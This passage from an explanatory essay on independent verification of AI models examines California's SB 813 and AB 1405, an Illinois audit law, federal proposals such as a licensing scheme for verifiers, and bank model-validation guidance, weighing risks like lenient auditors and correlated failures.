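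Hadfield and Clark would have a group of experts decide whether a regulator's work justifies "high confidence" in the models it tests for the risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. This is sensible, but the experts would mostly be judging methods, since there would be no results to count. The government would also need some of the same scarce experts as the regulators. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would need more technical staff, and that two or three developers may be too few to support several competing regulators.

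One of Clark and Hadfield's more hopeful precedents is a medical device program that became fully operational in 2017. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit of a manufacturer by an approved private auditor, and officials watch some of the audits to check the auditors. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge the program, and its growth may only show that manufacturers like fewer audits. The audits cover quality management, as did TÜV Rheinland's audits of the implant maker PIP.

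### A registry that users enforce

Hadfield also co-wrote the 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues for a national registry of the most capable models. The government would run the registry with little help from private firms, and developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year.

The proposal would be enforced mainly through the businesses that use AI models. They would be allowed to use only registered models, and fines based on a developer's annual turnover would be a secondary measure. This is practical because a government can inspect businesses at home, while it may struggle to collect a fine from a foreign developer, and a business can look up a model in minutes.

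The rule would also force every business that depended on a widely used model to stop using it at the same time if the government removed it from the registry, whether or not the model was dangerous. A grace period would help, like the nine months that the EU can allow when a notified body loses its designation.

### How SB 813 lost its legal protection

California has legislated on the people who check AI models rather than listing the models. Its main law, SB 813, began in 2025 as a much stronger bill. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sponsored it. Hadfield calls Fathom's staff colleagues.

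The March 2025 text let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been an affirmative defense, so anyone sued for an injury caused by a certified model could have won by proving the certification, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that certification could become "a strategic asset that delivers legal protection and reputational advantage". This legal protection fits Partnoy's concept of a regulatory license.

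The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable.

According to the analysis, deployers would have had a reason not to examine certified models, because their findings could be used to show that they had caused harm intentionally. The rule would have made investigation legally risky for deployers, whereas credit ratings only made it unprofitable for banks. Another concern in the analysis is that certifiers might lower their standards to attract clients. Certifiers would have audited their own independence, and the attorney general would have had no power to change their plans. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations,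 including itself, could qualify.

According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a presumption of reasonable care, which an injured person could overcome with contrary evidence. Because the presumption covered only developers, the company with the self-driving cars would again have been liable for its own carelessness, so it would have had a reason to test the software.

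California's SB 813 stalled in committee in May 2025, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*, and came back in revised form in January 2026. The new version would create a state commission to designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which would certify models. By June the bill also called for the commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and one for companies that wanted to show they did more than the law required. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could have the expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI.

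Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

| Version | Who would check models | Effect in an injury suit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certifiers designated by the attorney general | Complete defense for anyone sued, except for intentional misconduct |
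| May 2025 | Certifiers designated by the attorney general | Court presumes that the developer used reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | IVOs designated by a commission | None mentioned in the official analysis |
| July 2026 | Auditors and IVOs using the commission's standards | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Signed law | IVOs designated by a state agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

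The final wording gives developers little they did not already have. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, had pointed out in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. The clause also refers only to "the fact that an audit has been performed", not to what the auditor found. A developer can tell the jury that it hired an auditor, but the injured person's lawyer will presumably ask whether it fixed the problems the auditor reported.

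### What the law leaves to the verifiers

By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for removing them. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider the applicant's technical expertise, its independence from the companies it assesses and how it handles conflicts of interest, according to the signed text of SB 813 on GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation. Designated IVOs report annually to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding.

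If IVOs use different tests, developers are less likely to share a blind spot than if they all prepare for one official test. But the August amendments weakened the separation between builder, tester and standard-setter, which Fathom considers essential in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Under the signed law, working groups will identify existing standards, but no state body has to write any, and the tester largely proposes the criteria it tests against.

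An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This rule would probably have stopped an agency from charging a banker less when it refused to give the grade the banker wanted. But it would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where auditors had a reason to be lenient so that the plants would hire them again. California's law does not assign verifiers at random or require anyone to repeat their tests.

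The law also falls short of Clark and Hadfield's advice on funding because it sets no fees for IVOs and appropriates no money to oversee them. For comparison, the agency estimated that running the auditor program in an earlier version of a companion bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

California should find it easier to withdraw a designation than the SEC would have. No company needs an IVO's approval to sell or use a model, so removing a bad IVO would not force anyone to stop. Under the March 2025 version, every developer and deployer relying on a decertified model would have lost a legal defense at once, which might have made the attorney general hesitate to withdraw a designation.

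### A registry of auditors

The companion law, AB 1405, requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. Auditors must pay an annual fee, put their registration number on advertisements and sign a statement that each audit followed the law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

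An earlier draft would have banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to the official summary, the final law instead bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit, and bans any audit where a financial, employment or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair independence. This keeps more of a small pool of experts available, but an auditor who expects a job offer right after the audit has much the same reason to be lenient as one who is already negotiating.

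A covered audit assesses the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could correctly report that a developer had followed its published safety plan even if the plan was poor. The summary describes the information that auditors must give the agency but does not mention any test of their skill. A customer can usefully learn from the registry that the state can discipline an auditor, but not whether the auditor is competent.

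Neither law requires a company to undergo an audit. Several earlier California bills, including those on powerful models and on companion chatbots, would have required audits, but legislators either dropped the requirement or failed to pass the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may conduct audits and what standards they must apply. Industry groups had raised the same objection, calling the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent".

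### Does designation amount to endorsement?

Supporters of the California laws want to build the auditing profession first. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wrote to legislators that no reliable standards existed for who is qualified to test advanced AI. OpenAI also supported both laws, according to Xinhua.

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI, opposed California's SB 813, under which the state would designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). In its letter, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (Business Software Alliance, 2026), the group argues that the state should first decide which uses of AI need an outside check. It also warns that a state designation can "convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public" even if the designated organization is weak. SB 813 does not require an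 IVO to have a minimum level of experience, accreditation from a recognized body or independently validated methods.

The group speaks for companies that might have to pay for audits, and it prefers that companies assess their own risks. But its warning fits the history of credit ratings. The Financial Stability Board concluded that people had mistaken the official use of ratings for a seal of approval. SB 813 requires the agency to state on its website that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system or model. This disclaimer does not cover the IVOs, whose expertise the state officially recognizes.

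For now, the recognition has little legal effect. The SEC's recognition of the rating agency DBRS was valuable to companies because many rules already referred to recognized agencies, and no comparable set of rules refers to IVOs yet. But the SEC's category also began in a single rule, and other regulators then found it convenient to use. If later California laws require a model to have an IVO's approval, the agency's criteria will matter much more.

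The Business Software Alliance also expects companies to buy audits defensively, because a jury may wonder why a company didn't have one. It asked legislators to specify that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The signed law provides only that the chapter creates no liability solely for failing to comply with a standard. Defensive audits would be a waste if superficial, but they would be an improvement at a company that had never let an outsider test its product.

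### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Unlike California, Illinois requires audits without first creating a registry of auditors. Its law covers developers that build the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Fox-Sowell reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the bill.

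The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, and must disclose conflicts of interest and describe its methods. The lead auditor signs the results, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend. State officials can read the full report, and the developer must publish a summary.

A bad report does not stop a developer from selling its model, according to the Assembly committee's description. It gives the state evidence for enforcement and may embarrass the company. Since the audit covers compliance with the law and with the developer's own plan, a developer that promised little could pass more easily than one that promised more. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but they have hardly begun to agree on what those are for AI.

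### Federal proposals

In June 2026 the federal government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its new model, Claude Fable 5, days after launch. Anthropic disputed that the technique the government had flagged was dangerous. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Hadfield wrote that there was no neutral way to settle the dispute. She was arguing for the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released that month as a discussion draft.

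The draft would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, license IVOs. Each large developer would have to hire one to assess its compliance and risk management continuously, with reports at least twice a year. IVOs would see unredacted documents, and the center could suspend or revoke their licenses. The government would define acceptable risk, keeping the separation between tester and standard-setter that California gave up.

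If an IVO found a model too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block its deployment. The IVO's finding could prompt a case but would not decide it, so this arrangement is weaker than hard-wiring. A judge would hear the developer's side before thousands of customers lost access. If an IVO wrongly approved a model, the error would be harder to catch, because an attorney general would be unlikely to sue over an approved model.

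Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in an essay the same month. He compared powerful models to airplanes and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that evaluators would not depend on the developers they assess. The MONITOR Act and two other bills pending in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models.

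Another idea is a regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. The firms must join FINRA and pay its fees. A single regulator for AI would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier. But its mistakes could affect every developer, and it would depend on its members for money and much of its expertise.

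| Law or proposal | What it requires | Legal weight of the verdict | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | State criteria for designating IVOs; no required audits | Relevant evidence in court | Signed September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of auditors | None set by registration itself | Signed September 2026; registry due by January 2029 |
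| Illinois | Yearly audit of the largest developers | Evidence for state officials | Signed July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Continuous checks by a licensed IVO | Can lead to a court order blocking a model | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before release | Condition of release | Pending in Congress |
| FINRA-style watchdog | Membership in one private regulator | Depends on the powers Congress gives it | Idea |

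### Banks that have to check for themselves

Bank regulators have taken nearly the opposite approach to models that banks buy. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose head had referred banks to the rating manuals in 1936, issued guidance on the risk of relying on faulty models. The 2011 version had no list of approved models and expected each bank to validate the models it used, including those from vendors. The agencies revised the guidance in April 2026.

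A bank buying a model was supposed to ask the vendor how it worked, what it was for and how the vendor had tested it. If the vendor refused to reveal its code, as vendors often do, the bank was supposed to rely more on other checks, such as changing the inputs to see how the results changed, or comparing the results with another model's. It then had to monitor the model on its own customers and plan for the vendor withdrawing it.

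Suppose a vendor's model predicts that 200 of a bank's 10,000 borrowers (2%) will default, and 280 do. If the defaults were independent, chance would typically move the total by only about 14, so the model is almost certainly wrong for this bank. A recession could explain the gap, since it makes many borrowers default together, but the bank would need to know that too. A national certifier that tested the model on other banks' customers could easily have missed the problem.

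This approach directly addresses mechanistic reliance, because banks have to keep checking, and correlated failure, because different banks may catch different flaws. Capture is still possible, since a bank's staff may not want to reject a model their managers have already bought. But bank examiners can review the banks' checks, which gives the requirement more force than O'Connor's speech in 1936.

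Language models are harder to validate in this way than credit models, because there is often no single outcome to count. A bank could still have its staff grade a random sample of a chatbot's answers. If they checked 300 and found no serious errors, the bank could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the chatbot's answers to similar questions contained serious errors. The bank would have to repeat the check when the vendor changed the model. It would also learn little about rare failures or deliberate attacks.

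Cost is also a serious drawback. A large bank can employ a validation team, but a small one may have nobody who can tell a good test from a bad one. The 2011 guidance allowed banks to hire outsiders, as long as somebody at the bank could understand and judge their work. A certifier could help small banks by publishing its test data and methods with its verdict, so they could repeat the most relevant tests on their own customers.
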